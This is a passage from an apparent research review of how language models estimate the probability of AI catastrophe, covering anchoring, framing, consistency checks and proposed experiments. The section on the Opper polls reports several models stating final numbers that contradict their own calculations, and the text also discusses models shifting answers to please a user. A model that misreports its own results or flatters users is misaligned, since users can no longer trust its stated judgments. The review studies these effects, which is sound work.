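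Overconfidence can also make a model's probability for an event too high or too low. On a quiz, a model that gives 95% too often is right less often than its stated confidence implies. If asked whether AI will cause human extinction and how confident it is, the same model might answer "no, 95%", which implies a 5% risk. If asked directly for the risk, it might answer 10%. A habit learned on factual questions could therefore lower the implied p(doom) in one format and have little effect in another. This is only a possibility, but it is a reason not to mix confidence in a "no" with directly stated risks.

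A proper comparison would need a model with open weights and a few hundred runs. Researchers could ask the general question from the 2023 survey with and without reasoning, and record the stated numbers and the probabilities of the alternatives. They could then use several prompts to ask for a "yes" or "no" about the same event, and record the token probabilities. If the model always answers "no" while stating risks of around 10%, the "no" is probably its best guess, as Wagner and Abend would expect. If the yes-or-no probability changes as much between prompts as it did for Kim and Kang, it would be a poor measure of p(doom).

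## How numbers and wording in the prompt move the estimate

A number in a prompt can pull a model's estimate towards it, even if the number is irrelevant to the question. Psychologists call such a number an anchor. A user who asks whether the risk from AI is above or below 50% supplies an anchor, and so does one who first mentions Geoffrey Hinton's range of 10% to 20%. Other changes in wording can also move the estimate, and it should move when the new wording describes a different event.

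Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of these effects on p(doom). Most of the evidence comes from factual questions, arithmetic problems and forecasts of ordinary events.

### Measuring the pull of an anchor

Researchers ask the same question once with a high anchor and once with a low one. The log anchoring index compares the two answers:

index = ln(high-anchor estimate / low-anchor estimate) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

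An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differ by the same factor as the anchors. If a model answers 8% after an anchor of 5% and 12% after an anchor of 20%, the index is ln(12 / 8) / ln(20 / 5), or 0.29.

The index also has a simple interpretation as a weight. Suppose the answer is a mixture of the anchor a and the estimate b that the model would give without it:

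estimate = a^w × b^(1 − w)

The index then equals w. In the example, the anchor has a weight of 29% and b is about 9.7%. A third prompt with no anchor would test this. If the model answered 8% to that prompt, only the high anchor would have moved its estimate.

Logarithms suit small risks because they treat a rise from 1% to 2% like a rise from 10% to 20%. But the index depends slightly on whether the probabilities are for catastrophe or for avoiding it. The same anchors and answers give an index of 0.26 when expressed as chances of avoiding catastrophe. Using log-odds instead of logarithms gives 0.29 in both cases.

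The index doesn't show whether the model made a mistake. A randomly generated number contains no information about AI, so it should get zero weight. A well-informed forecaster's estimate is evidence, and the right weight depends on how much information the model already has. If a model can already give the correct height of a mountain, a wrong figure from a guidebook shouldn't change its answer. Nobody knows the risk of an AI catastrophe, so it may be reasonable to give someone else's estimate considerable weight.

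### Random numbers and reliable sources

In the single-author preprint *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested recent models with both kinds of anchor on 50 factual questions with numerical answers. Each anchor was the true value either multiplied or divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt presented the anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the true value was higher or lower. Another attributed the same number to a reliable reference source.

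| Model and reasoning setting | Index for random numbers (95% interval) | Index for a "reliable" source (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, medium | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
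| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 practically ignored random numbers but gave the supposedly reliable source almost half the weight, as one would hope from a forecaster who isn't sure of the answer. Their estimates were typically 42% and 49% higher, respectively, when that source gave the high figure than when it gave the low one.

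The results for the two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B, are too imprecise to interpret. Qwen3-8B has an index of 0.95 for random numbers, but the interval includes zero. The anchors differ by only a factor of 2.25, so chance differences between answers have a large effect on the index. If two answers to one question happen to differ by a factor of two, the index for that question moves by ln 2 / ln 2.25, or 0.85.

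The values for the commercial models may also be low because the models had memorised the answers. In a trial with ten other questions, GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the true value in 80% to 85% of answers without an anchor, so Jhang dropped the planned significance tests of anchoring for them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the true value in 70%. A question about extinction has no true value to memorise, so a random number could influence the answer more. However, if a model has memorised a survey median, an anchor may shift its answer as little as it would for a memorised fact.

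### Asking for several weighted estimates

Asking for several weighted estimates and averaging them, a proposed remedy, had no consistent benefit in Jhang's anchoring test. With five weighted estimates instead of a single answer, the index for random numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B and rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b, but either change could be due to chance. The "reliable" source gained influence with all six models and settings, clearly in three.

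A separate experiment tested how the weights themselves behave by having four models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4, Nemotron 3.5 Super and Spark X2.6) solve probability problems with exact answers. Each problem required updating a starting probability in light of evidence.

| Request | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Show the arithmetic, then answer | 0.8 |
| Give one answer | 5.1 |
| Give several estimates without weights | 7.8 |
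| Give several estimates with weights | 10.5 |

Asking for weights added 2.75 points to the error. Averaging the same replies without their weights changed the error by only 0.05 points, so Jhang's averaging method hardly mattered. The models evidently gave different estimates because the prompt asked for weights.

These results come from smaller models working on problems with a correct solution, so they don't establish which format gives a better p(doom). But they do show that asking for a weighted set of estimates may produce a different average from asking for a single number, so answers from the two formats shouldn't be combined in one dataset without checking for a difference.

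### How anchors act inside a model

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, traced an anchor's influence inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that processes text in 32 successive layers. They disrupted the model's input, then restored its internal state for one word at one layer at a time and measured how much of the original answer returned. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the layers before the middle. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning that it comes from an early association between words and later processing can dilute it. However, they traced only ten questions in one model.

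In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) compared four Qwen and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine possible values and put a sentence about a slot machine before each one. The control version replaced the slot machine's number with a string of X's, to separate the effect of the number from that of the extra sentence.

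High numbers raised all four models' answers, and low numbers lowered them. The effect was largest in the post-trained version of Qwen, where a high anchor shifted the average answer by 20% of the range between the lowest and highest options. Owusu and colleagues then looked for the connections inside each model that produced the effect. High and low anchors used largely the same connections, which were mostly in the middle and later layers of Qwen but in the earlier layers of Llama. The finding that anchoring is shallow may therefore not hold for every model. Post-training changed which individual connections mattered most, but not their general location.

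*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) reports the experiment closest in form to a p(doom) question, because the answers were percentages. The prompts mentioned a roulette wheel that had landed on a number such as 10 or 65, then asked what percentage of the countries in the United Nations belonged to some group. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability each model assigned to every whole percentage from 0% to 100% and took the expected value. Higher anchors mostly raised the expected value, by amounts that varied widely between the six models. All six are small and old, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current systems.

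Measuring token probabilities is still useful for p(doom). Models tend to round the numbers they state, so a test that records only the replies could miss a small anchoring effect that the token probabilities would show.

### Whether reasoning reduces anchoring

Huang and colleagues also compared how often anchors affected the answers of 11 models. They asked 100 questions, mostly about facts, and ran each version 100 times. A question counted as anchored if the effect was statistically significant and exceeded a minimum size. Anchors affected 61% of the questions for the smallest model and 27% for GPT-4o. The figures were 25% for DeepSeek-R1 and 22% for Qwen3-235B, which both write out their reasoning before they answer.

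This is weak evidence that reasoning is the cause, because the models also differ in size, training and knowledge. Changing the instructions given to the same model had mixed results. Telling the models to set a standard for judging the question and then rethink the answer reduced the share from 35% to 25% for Llama 3.1 8B, but left it at about 40% for Qwen2.5 7B. Asking them to think carefully didn't help either model.

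Other studies also disagree about whether reasoning reduces anchoring. Jhang reports that Takenami and colleagues found less anchoring in reasoning models during simulated price negotiations, whereas Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when told to reason step by step or ignore the anchor. Part of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "reasoning". A developer can train a model to check its work over thousands of tokens, but a user who asks a model to think step by step may get only a few sentences justifying the first number that came up.

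Jhang's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash avoid this problem, because the same model answered at a low and a high reasoning setting. The index for random numbers was close to zero at both settings, so more reasoning could hardly lower it. The index for the "reliable" source fell from 0.22 at the low setting to 0.01 at the high one. On factual questions this drop is an improvement, because the source was always wrong and more reasoning could help the model recall the right value. On p(doom), the model has no correct answer to recall, and more reasoning might bring up more published estimates, which can act as anchors themselves.

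### Wording that changes the event

A framing effect is a change in the answer when only the wording or format of the question changes. Many variations of the p(doom) question also change the event being estimated, but the rules of probability still limit how their answers may differ.

| Change to the question | What consistent answers look like |
|---|---|
| Extinction alone, instead of extinction or permanent disempowerment | The same or lower |
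| A deadline of 2100, instead of none | The same or lower |
| "Given that AGI arrives", instead of no condition | The same or higher, if only AGI could cause the catastrophe |
| "1 in N", instead of a percentage | The same probability |
| The chance of avoiding the catastrophe | 100% minus the original answer |
| A different list of options | The option closest to the same probability |

The condition "given that AGI arrives" can matter a good deal. If only AGI could cause the catastrophe, then

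P(catastrophe given AGI) = P(catastrophe) / P(AGI)

A forecaster who puts the overall risk of AI catastrophe at 10% and the chance that AGI ever arrives at 80% should answer 12.5% when asked for the risk if AGI arrives. If the forecaster instead puts the chance of AGI at 40%, the answer should be 25%. Two models could therefore give the same estimate of the risk if AGI arrives but very different estimates of the overall risk, because they assign different probabilities to its arrival.

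The rules usually determine only the direction of a change, not its size. The risk of extinction can't be higher than the risk of extinction or disempowerment, but no formula gives the difference between them. The two can be equal only if permanent disempowerment without extinction has zero probability.

In the 2023 survey, the researchers' answers followed these rules on the question with a 100-year limit but not on the one about loss of control, perhaps because a specific cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. A language model could show the same pattern because texts about loss of control probably contain higher estimates than texts about AI in general.

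### Scales, frames and lists of options

Asking for odds instead of a percentage can change the estimate, even though 10% and "1 in 10" are the same probability, because each format makes different numbers easy to write. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely may answer 1% when asked for a percentage because it is the smallest whole number above zero. In a "1 in N" format, one in a million is as easy to write as one in a hundred.

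Grace and colleagues mention a study of college graduates in which how the question was asked changed the answers by nearly six orders of magnitude, almost the gap between 5% and 1 in 20 million. Researchers would therefore need to test more than one scale before treating a model's 10% as firm.

Changing the scale affects how models answer problems with known answers. Jhang asked four models for probabilities on scales from 0 to 100, 0 to 13 and 0 to 15, then converted everything to percentages. When the problems contained percentages, the average error was about 7 points higher on either of the short scales than on the 0 to 100 scale, even though the models copied less. On the 0 to 100 scale, 31% of replies repeated a number from the question, compared with 1% to 2% on the short scales.

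Describing the same information positively or negatively can also change a model's estimate. In another of Jhang's tests, a problem gave either the success rates or the failure rates of two groups and asked for the overall chance of success. Direct answers to the two versions differed by 9.2 points on average across four models. The difference disappeared when the prompt asked for the arithmetic first.

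This effect was uneven across models. Jhang's figures imply that nearly all the error in the direct answers came from Gemma 4, which was wrong by more than 30 points on average, while the other three models made almost no mistakes. A test of p(doom) that reports only an average over models could hide a similar difference. The same remedy also wouldn't work there, because the risk of extinction can't be calculated from agreed facts.

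A list of options adds several numbers to the prompt and rules out all others. If the options are 1%, 10%, 50% and 90%, a model that would otherwise answer 25% has to choose 10% or 50%. The list may also suggest what a normal answer is. An answer of 25% seems cautious when most of the options are above 50%, and alarmist when most are below 5%. Other required answer formats also affect what a model can say, as the discussion of refusals showed.

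### Personas, opinions and languages

Forecasting prompts often give the model a role. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024. The average forecast was 45.3% both with a plain prompt and with one that asked the model to act as a superforecaster. Across all 38 prompts, the average stayed between 42.7% and 47.9%.

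The persona pushed individual forecasts further from 50% in both directions, to an average distance of 17.1 points, compared with 13.4 for the plain prompt. The forecasts were no more accurate. If the same thing happened with p(doom), an estimate already below 50% would tend to fall. A superforecaster persona could also lower the estimate if the model associates superforecasters with their published estimates of AI extinction risk, which are far below those of AI researchers.

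Schoenegger and colleagues found that telling models to use Bayesian reasoning clearly reduced their accuracy. This is a reason for caution about the AGI forecasts that Davide and colleagues collected in 2024, because many models described a Bayesian update of the 1% base rate given in the prompt. Telling models to beware of anchoring moved their forecasts closer to 50% without making them more accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues added no anchors of their own, so their study doesn't show whether such a warning reduces the effect of anchors.

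A user's stated opinion is harder to classify because it could be an irrelevant anchor, useful evidence or a hint about which answer would please the user. Jhang tested something similar with 32 everyday decisions, asking models for the probability that one of two options was better for a person. An independent adviser's recommendation changed the answer by about 50 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 53 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A default that the prompt described as randomly chosen changed it by less than 2 points for either model.

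A user who writes "I think p(doom) is 50%" provides more information than a random default, but usually less than an adviser who has studied the case. Suppose a model would otherwise answer 10%, and averages its log-odds with the user's. Giving the user's opinion 10% of the weight raises the answer to 12%, and giving it half the weight raises the answer to 25%. An answer of 25% would be hard to defend if the prompt contained no other information about the user, but might be sensible if the user had an excellent forecasting record. To test for flattery, researchers could attribute the same opinion to the user in one prompt and to a stranger in another. A larger shift toward the opinion when it is the user's would suggest that the model was adjusting its answer to agree with the user.

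Translating a question can change the event it describes as well as its wording. The German word "Entmachtung", an obvious translation of "disempowerment", usually refers to stripping a ruler or an institution of power. A German question that uses it may therefore describe a milder outcome than the English original. Models may also have learned from different discussions of AI in each language. A difference between the English and German answers would be a framing effect only if both versions described the same event.

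### What the Opper polls illustrate

Opper, a company that sells AI software, publishes polls in which several models answer the same question. The polls are useful as examples because some models answer differently worded questions in different polls. However, they are not controlled experiments, and each shows only one answer per model.

Opper's *What is your p(doom)* asked about human extinction or permanent disempowerment from superintelligent AI and offered eight ranges. Opper's *Chance AI ends humanity* offered eight single numbers, including 3%, 10% and 25%, and let the models respond to one another's arguments. Four models appeared in both.

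| Model | Extinction or disempowerment | AI ends humanity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26–50% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26–50% | 10%, after first choosing 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1–10% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1–10% | 10% |

Claude's two answers could be consistent, but only if it puts the chance of permanent disempowerment without extinction at 16% or more. In the second poll, it stressed that literal extinction is much less likely than other catastrophes. But the list of options and the debate changed at the same time as the event, so nobody can tell which change caused the drop.

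The debate clearly affected Kimi K2.5, which moved from 25% to 10% and credited the other models' arguments. Five of the six participants also mentioned expert surveys, usually citing medians of 5% to 10%. The list of answers had no 5% option, so a model with an estimate of 5% had to choose between 3% and 10%. Every model that mentioned the surveys chose 10% or more. Opper's page reports the result inconsistently, first as five votes out of six for 10% and then as unanimous agreement.

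The two open polls mentioned earlier come closer to comparing estimates of the same event. Both asked for the probability of catastrophic, existential or suffering risks from advanced AI, without a list of options. One asked for reasoning and a confidence interval, and the other for a mathematical model. DeepSeek V3.2 answered 10–20% in Opper's poll with ordinary reasoning and 64% in the one that required a mathematical model. Grok 4's answer rose only from 10% to 12%.

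Requiring a mathematical model changed the poll answers, but the new answers often didn't match the calculations behind them. Opper shows that Grok 4 multiplied its factors to get 7.8% and then reported 12%, vaguely citing other scenarios. Trinity Large Thinking calculated 10.6% and reported 7%, although the prompt had forbidden changes after the calculation. GPT-5.5 Pro reported 1%, but its formula and inputs give about 24%.

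GLM 5 also gave inconsistent estimates, choosing 25% for the chance that AI ends humanity but calculating 4% for the broader category of catastrophic or existential outcomes. The 4% covered only the next 50 years, which might explain part of the difference. Without repeated runs, we also can't rule out that GLM 5 would give answers this far apart to the same prompt.

### A small test for p(doom)

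A factorial experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could start with three features of the prompt, write a version for every combination, and run each version many times in random order.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Event | Human extinction; human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Answer format | A percentage; "1 in N" |
| Number in the prompt | None; 4 or 25 from a random-number generator; 4% or 25% from a reliable source |

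This makes 20 prompts (2 × 2 × 5). With 25 runs of each, the experiment would take 500 calls per model, or 5,000 for ten models, and would cost about $53 at the average price per call in Kauk's survey. Every prompt should ask for a single number and leave out Kauk's list of causes, which may have raised the estimates in his survey.

The numbers 4 and 25 are convenient because 4% and 25% are a factor of 2.5 below and above Kauk's median of 10%. They also swap places between the formats, since 4% is 1 in 25 and 25% is 1 in 4. If a model is responding to the value of a source's 25% estimate, its answer should move towards "1 in 4". If its answer moves towards "1 in 25" instead, it is copying digits. The prompts without an anchor should keep the sentence about the random-number generator and replace its output with X's, as Owusu and colleagues did with their slot machine.

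Researchers could analyse the logarithm of each answer, after converting every "1 in N" to a probability. Suppose repeated answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.4 on this scale, roughly what Kauk's reliability figures suggest for an estimate near 10%. With 25 runs per anchor, the standard error of the anchoring index is

0.4 × √(2 / 25) / ln(25 / 4) ≈ 0.06

It would be 0.14 with anchors as close together as Jhang's. The effects of the event and the answer format would be easier to detect, because each comparison would have 250 answers on each side. A difference between 10.0% and 10.7% would be about two standard errors if the effect is similar across the other versions of the prompt.

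Researchers should report the results separately for each model and decide beforehand what counts as an error. Errors would include a clear response to the random number, a higher probability for extinction alone than for the broader event, and a different probability in the "1 in N" format. The size of any response to the reliable source would show how easily a quoted forecast can move the estimate, but that response would not be an error. Repeating the experiment at each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings would test whether more reasoning reduces any of these effects.

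The remaining features could each have a smaller test that changes one thing in a basic prompt:

- a deadline of 2100
- the condition that AGI arrives
- a superforecaster persona
- an opinion of 1% or 50%, from the user or from a stranger
- a German translation that a second person has translated back into English to check the event
- two lists of options that share 1% and 10% but otherwise contain mostly smaller or mostly larger numbers.

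With 25 runs of each version, a change from 10% to 12.5% would be about two standard errors. The simplest check is to compare answers from the two lists of options. A model with a stable estimate near 10% should choose 10% from both. If it chooses a higher number from one list and a lower number from the other, the options have influenced its answer.

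## Whether the answers repeat and fit together

A model's estimate can change from run to run, and its answers to related questions may contradict each other. Researchers can test for both problems without knowing the true risk of an AI catastrophe.

### How much the answer varies between runs

Kauk measured repetition with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between models or settings and not from chance between runs. If σ_b is the standard deviation between models or settings, and σ_w the standard deviation between runs of the same one, the ICC for the mean of k runs is

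ICC(k) = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w² / k)

An ICC of 1 would mean that each model gave the same number every time. Kauk's result was 0.54 for a single run (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.62) and 0.85 for the mean of five runs (0.81 to 0.89). Nearly half of the variation in single answers was therefore due to chance.

These shares can be turned into percentage points, because the means of five runs had a standard deviation of 4.6 points:

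σ_b ≈ 4.6 × √0.85 ≈ 4.24

σ_w ≈ 4.24 × √(0.46 / 0.54) ≈ 3.91

standard deviation of single answers ≈ √(4.24² + 3.91²) ≈ 5.8

The results are approximate because the ICC covers all reasoning settings, while the 4.6-point figure covers only the default ones. Even so, 5.8 points is far below the researchers' 23.0.

A run-to-run standard deviation of 3.9 points is large for an estimate near 10%. A change from 7% on one run to 12% on the next is not unusual. Averaging five runs reduces the standard error to about 1.7 points, which is still too large to distinguish models with similar averages. If one model averages 8% over five runs and another averages 12%, the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors.

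The ICC also depends on how much the models differ from each other. Among the newer half of Kauk's models, the five-run means had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If these models' answers varied between runs as much as those of the whole group, the ICC for a single run would be about 0.36, even though their answers would be just as repeatable.

Answers about the most likely cause of a catastrophe were fairly stable across runs. In 72% of the combinations of model and reasoning setting, all runs gave the same cause. Loss of control made up 88% of the answers at the default settings. If each run had independently picked it with that probability, only about 53% of combinations would have picked it in all five runs.

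A model's forecasts of AGI may vary more between runs than its p(doom). Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, sent identical prompts to four models five times each. The answers varied most near 50% and least near 0% or 100%, as people's answers do. The four models are old, but if the pattern still holds, an answer of around 50% for AGI by 2040 would need more runs than an answer of 10% for extinction.

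### Rules that related answers must follow

A set of probabilities is coherent if it follows the rules of probability. Four rules are especially useful for questions about AI:

| Rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to one | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | A 10% risk of catastrophe means a 90% chance of avoiding it |
| A later deadline can't lower the probability | P(A by 2050) ≤ P(A by 2100) | AGI by 2100 is at least as likely as AGI by 2050 |
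| Two events together can't be likelier than either alone | P(A and B) ≤ P(A) | "AGI and a catastrophe" is no likelier than AGI |
| A total must match its parts | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) | The risk with AGI and the risk without it, weighted by their chances, give the overall risk |

Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2100. It also gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AGI arrives by then. If q is the risk without AGI, the overall risk by 2100 must be

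0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × q = 18% + 0.1q

Since q lies between 0% and 100%, the overall risk lies between 18% and 28%. If the model answers 10% when asked for it directly, its answers are incoherent. It could make them coherent by raising the 10% to at least 18%, by lowering the 20% to 11%, or by lowering the chance of AGI to 50%. The rule shows that at least one of the three answers is wrong, but not which one.

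All three answers must refer to the same event and deadline. If the 20% also covered catastrophes after 2100, a 10% risk by 2100 could be coherent. Kauk's question had no deadline, so it would be unfair to combine his 10% with a model's forecast of AGI by 2100 and call the result a contradiction.

### What incoherent answers would cost in bets

Coherence can be measured in money by treating probabilities as prices. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 10% should be willing to buy or sell, for 10 cents, a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. If the forecaster's probabilities are incoherent, an opponent can combine several such contracts so that the forecaster loses money whatever happens. Philosophers call this a Dutch book.

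Against the model in the example, an opponent makes three trades:

- buy a contract for 10 cents that pays $1 if an AI catastrophe happens by 2100
- sell the model a contract for 20 cents that pays $1 if AGI and a catastrophe both come by 2100, with a refund if AGI doesn't arrive
- sell the model a contract for 18 cents that pays 20 cents if AGI arrives by 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Catastrophe contract | Contract with refund | AGI contract | Opponent's gain |
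|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AGI and catastrophe | +90 | −80 | −2 | 8 cents |
| AGI, no catastrophe | −10 | +20 | −2 | 8 cents |
| No AGI, no catastrophe | −10 | 0 | +18 | 8 cents |
| No AGI, but a catastrophe | +90 | 0 | +18 | 108 cents |

The guaranteed 8 cents are the gap between the 10% the model stated and the 18% its other answers require.

Multiplying all the stakes by the same number can make the loss as large as the opponent likes, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) notes. Researchers who want to compare degrees of incoherence therefore have to limit the stakes, an approach that *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) traces to the statistician Mark Schervish and his co-authors. Stakes can be limited in several ways.

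*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) expresses the loss as a share of the model's wealth. The largest guaranteed loss is D / (1 + D), where D is the distance between the current forecast and the average of the forecasts the model would give after learning something new. In the example, the model would learn whether AGI arrives. If there is no risk without AGI, D is 0.08 and the loss is about 7.4%.

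*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures incoherence by the smallest correction that would make all the answers coherent. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges of a variable, but 81.67% to both ranges together. The combined figure is 3.3 points higher than the sum of the other two, and changing each of the three numbers by 1.1 points would close the gap.

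Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, make errors near 0% and 100% more expensive. If a model gives an event the probability p and its negation the probability q, the guaranteed loss in their system is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The probabilities a model gives for extinction and for avoiding it should add up to 100%. Answers of 50% and 60% miss that total by ten points, and so do answers of 1% for extinction and 89% for avoiding it, but the loss is about 0.010 for the first pair and about 0.057 for the second. The measure is well suited to small risks because it penalizes the same gap more heavily when the risk is small.

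### Consistency checks on forecasts

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, with 1,220 variants in total. It scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong violations.

| Check | What counts as a strong violation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Negation | The two probabilities miss 100% by more than 20 points | 52.6% | 10.9% |
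| Paraphrase | Answers to different wordings are more than 20 points apart | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Order over time | Forecasts for five years are clearly out of order | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) and P(B given A) × P(A) differ by more than 4 points | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better except on Bayes' rule, which connects two conditional probabilities. But the Bayes' rule score isn't comparable with the others, because Fluri and colleagues took a square root only for that rule. A difference of 4 points was therefore enough to count as a strong violation, compared with 20 points for negation. The check on order over time is only indirect evidence about AGI deadlines, because it used quantities, such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year, rather than probabilities.

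Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times without rewording it and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong paraphrase violations.

Zhu and Griffiths looked for a pattern in the errors. They asked their four models about 24 pairs of events in 2025, half about the weather in England and half about politics and society, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One such sum is

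P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

Sums with as many positive as negative terms came out near zero on average. Sums with more positive terms, like this one, came out too high. Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a theory of human judgment in which people imagine a few cases and then pull the result towards 50%:

average stated probability = (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

Here θ is the underlying probability, N is the number of imagined cases and β is the strength of the pull. If N is 18 and β is 1, an underlying risk of 5% becomes a stated risk of 9.5%. If that 5% is split equally between four separate causes, each has an underlying risk of 1.25% but a stated risk of about 6.1%, and the four stated risks add up to 24.5%.

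There isn't enough evidence to conclude that today's models say 10% because they inflate a lower number. The formula has only been compared with older models, and Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data fit a rival theory based on random noise about as well. Overcounting does also appear in a newer system. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports results for Jev, a model that outputs probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Jev's probabilities for three mutually exclusive possibilities added up to 14 points more than 100%. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its negation differed from 100% by 6.4 points, compared with 12.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities and 29.3 for its token probabilities.

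Paleka and colleagues extended the earlier work to ten checks, each with 500 sets of related questions. They counted any loss of 0.01 or more as a failure. A model that gives an event 50% and its negation 60% has a loss of 0.01. On their two collections of questions, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% and 52% of the negation checks. It failed 27% and 18% of the checks in which one event implies another, as AGI by 2050 implies AGI by 2100. Those checks are easier to pass because they require only that the implied event get at least as high a probability as the event that implies it.

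More consistent forecasters were also more accurate on questions whose outcomes were known. Across models and prompts, the correlation between total inconsistency and the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, was 0.62 on one collection of questions and 0.49 on the other. But more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, and even the error rate on a general-knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. Inconsistency between the probabilities given to an event and its negation was a poor predictor of forecasting error, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Inconsistency in conditional probabilities was the best predictor, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71, so the question about catastrophe given AGI may be the most useful addition to a survey on p(doom).

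### Recent models and totals that don't match their parts

Current models mostly follow the simplest rules of probability. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that in its English test, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never gave two events together a higher probability than one of them alone. Mistral Large made this error in 10% of cases. But when a factor in the question changed step by step and the probability should have moved in one direction, all five models in the comparison got the order wrong in 28% to 33% of cases.

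Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the rule that a total must match its parts on seven recent models. A typical item describes reports from a news source along with the source's track record. In separate calls, the model gives the probability that a claim is true, the probability that the source is careful, and the probability of the claim for a careful and for a careless source. Potash then compares the direct answer with the total calculated from the other answers. He measures the gap in log-odds, which can be converted into percentages for a calculated total of 10%:

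| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Direct answer if the total is 10% and the gap is upwards | Persistent gap (log-odds) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 10.7% | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 11.1% | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 11.4% | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 12.1% | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 12.6% | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 12.6% | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 13.9% | 0.35 |

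The persistent gap is what remains after correcting for variation across three wordings of the same question. It gives large gaps extra weight, so it can exceed the average gap. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same average gap, but GLM's answers mostly scatter around a coherent value, so averaging several of them would help. Gemini's errors tend to persist when the wording changes. A model with persistent errors could give a very stable p(doom) that still contradicts its other answers. The estimates are uncertain, and the persistent gap could be zero for Claude Opus, Grok and GLM.

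The worked case, with 10% stated and at least 18% required, has a gap of 0.68. This is far above every model's average, but the averages include many items that only require a calculation from given numbers, where the gaps are close to zero. The gaps were largest on items that described the evidence in words and linked several claims, where Gemini averaged 0.64 and Claude Haiku 0.80. A question about AI catastrophe is more like these items than a calculation, so some models could plausibly contradict themselves by as much as in the worked case.

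Potash built the items from known numbers, so he also knew the correct probability for each one. Within every model, larger gaps between answers came with larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). This is partly automatic, since two answers far apart can't both be close to the truth. Longer reasoning wasn't associated with smaller gaps. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 reasoning tokens per answer and Gemini about 4,400.

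No published study seems to have run these checks on p(doom). A basic test would ask for the chance of AGI by 2100, the risk of catastrophe with and without it, the overall risk by 2100, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and the overall risk by 2050. Asking each of these six questions 25 times, in separate sessions, would take 150 calls per model and cost about $1.60 at the average price in Kauk's survey. The standard error of the direct answer would be around 0.8 points, small enough to detect a contradiction of 8 points if the other answers are similarly stable.

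### Estimates on questions that can be checked

Coherence tests compare a model only with itself. Another approach is to test the model on similar questions that have known answers, or at least estimates from a panel of experts. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, did this by adapting the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, read an anonymous summary of the group's arguments and revise their answers. Each of their panels consists of one language model in five expert roles.

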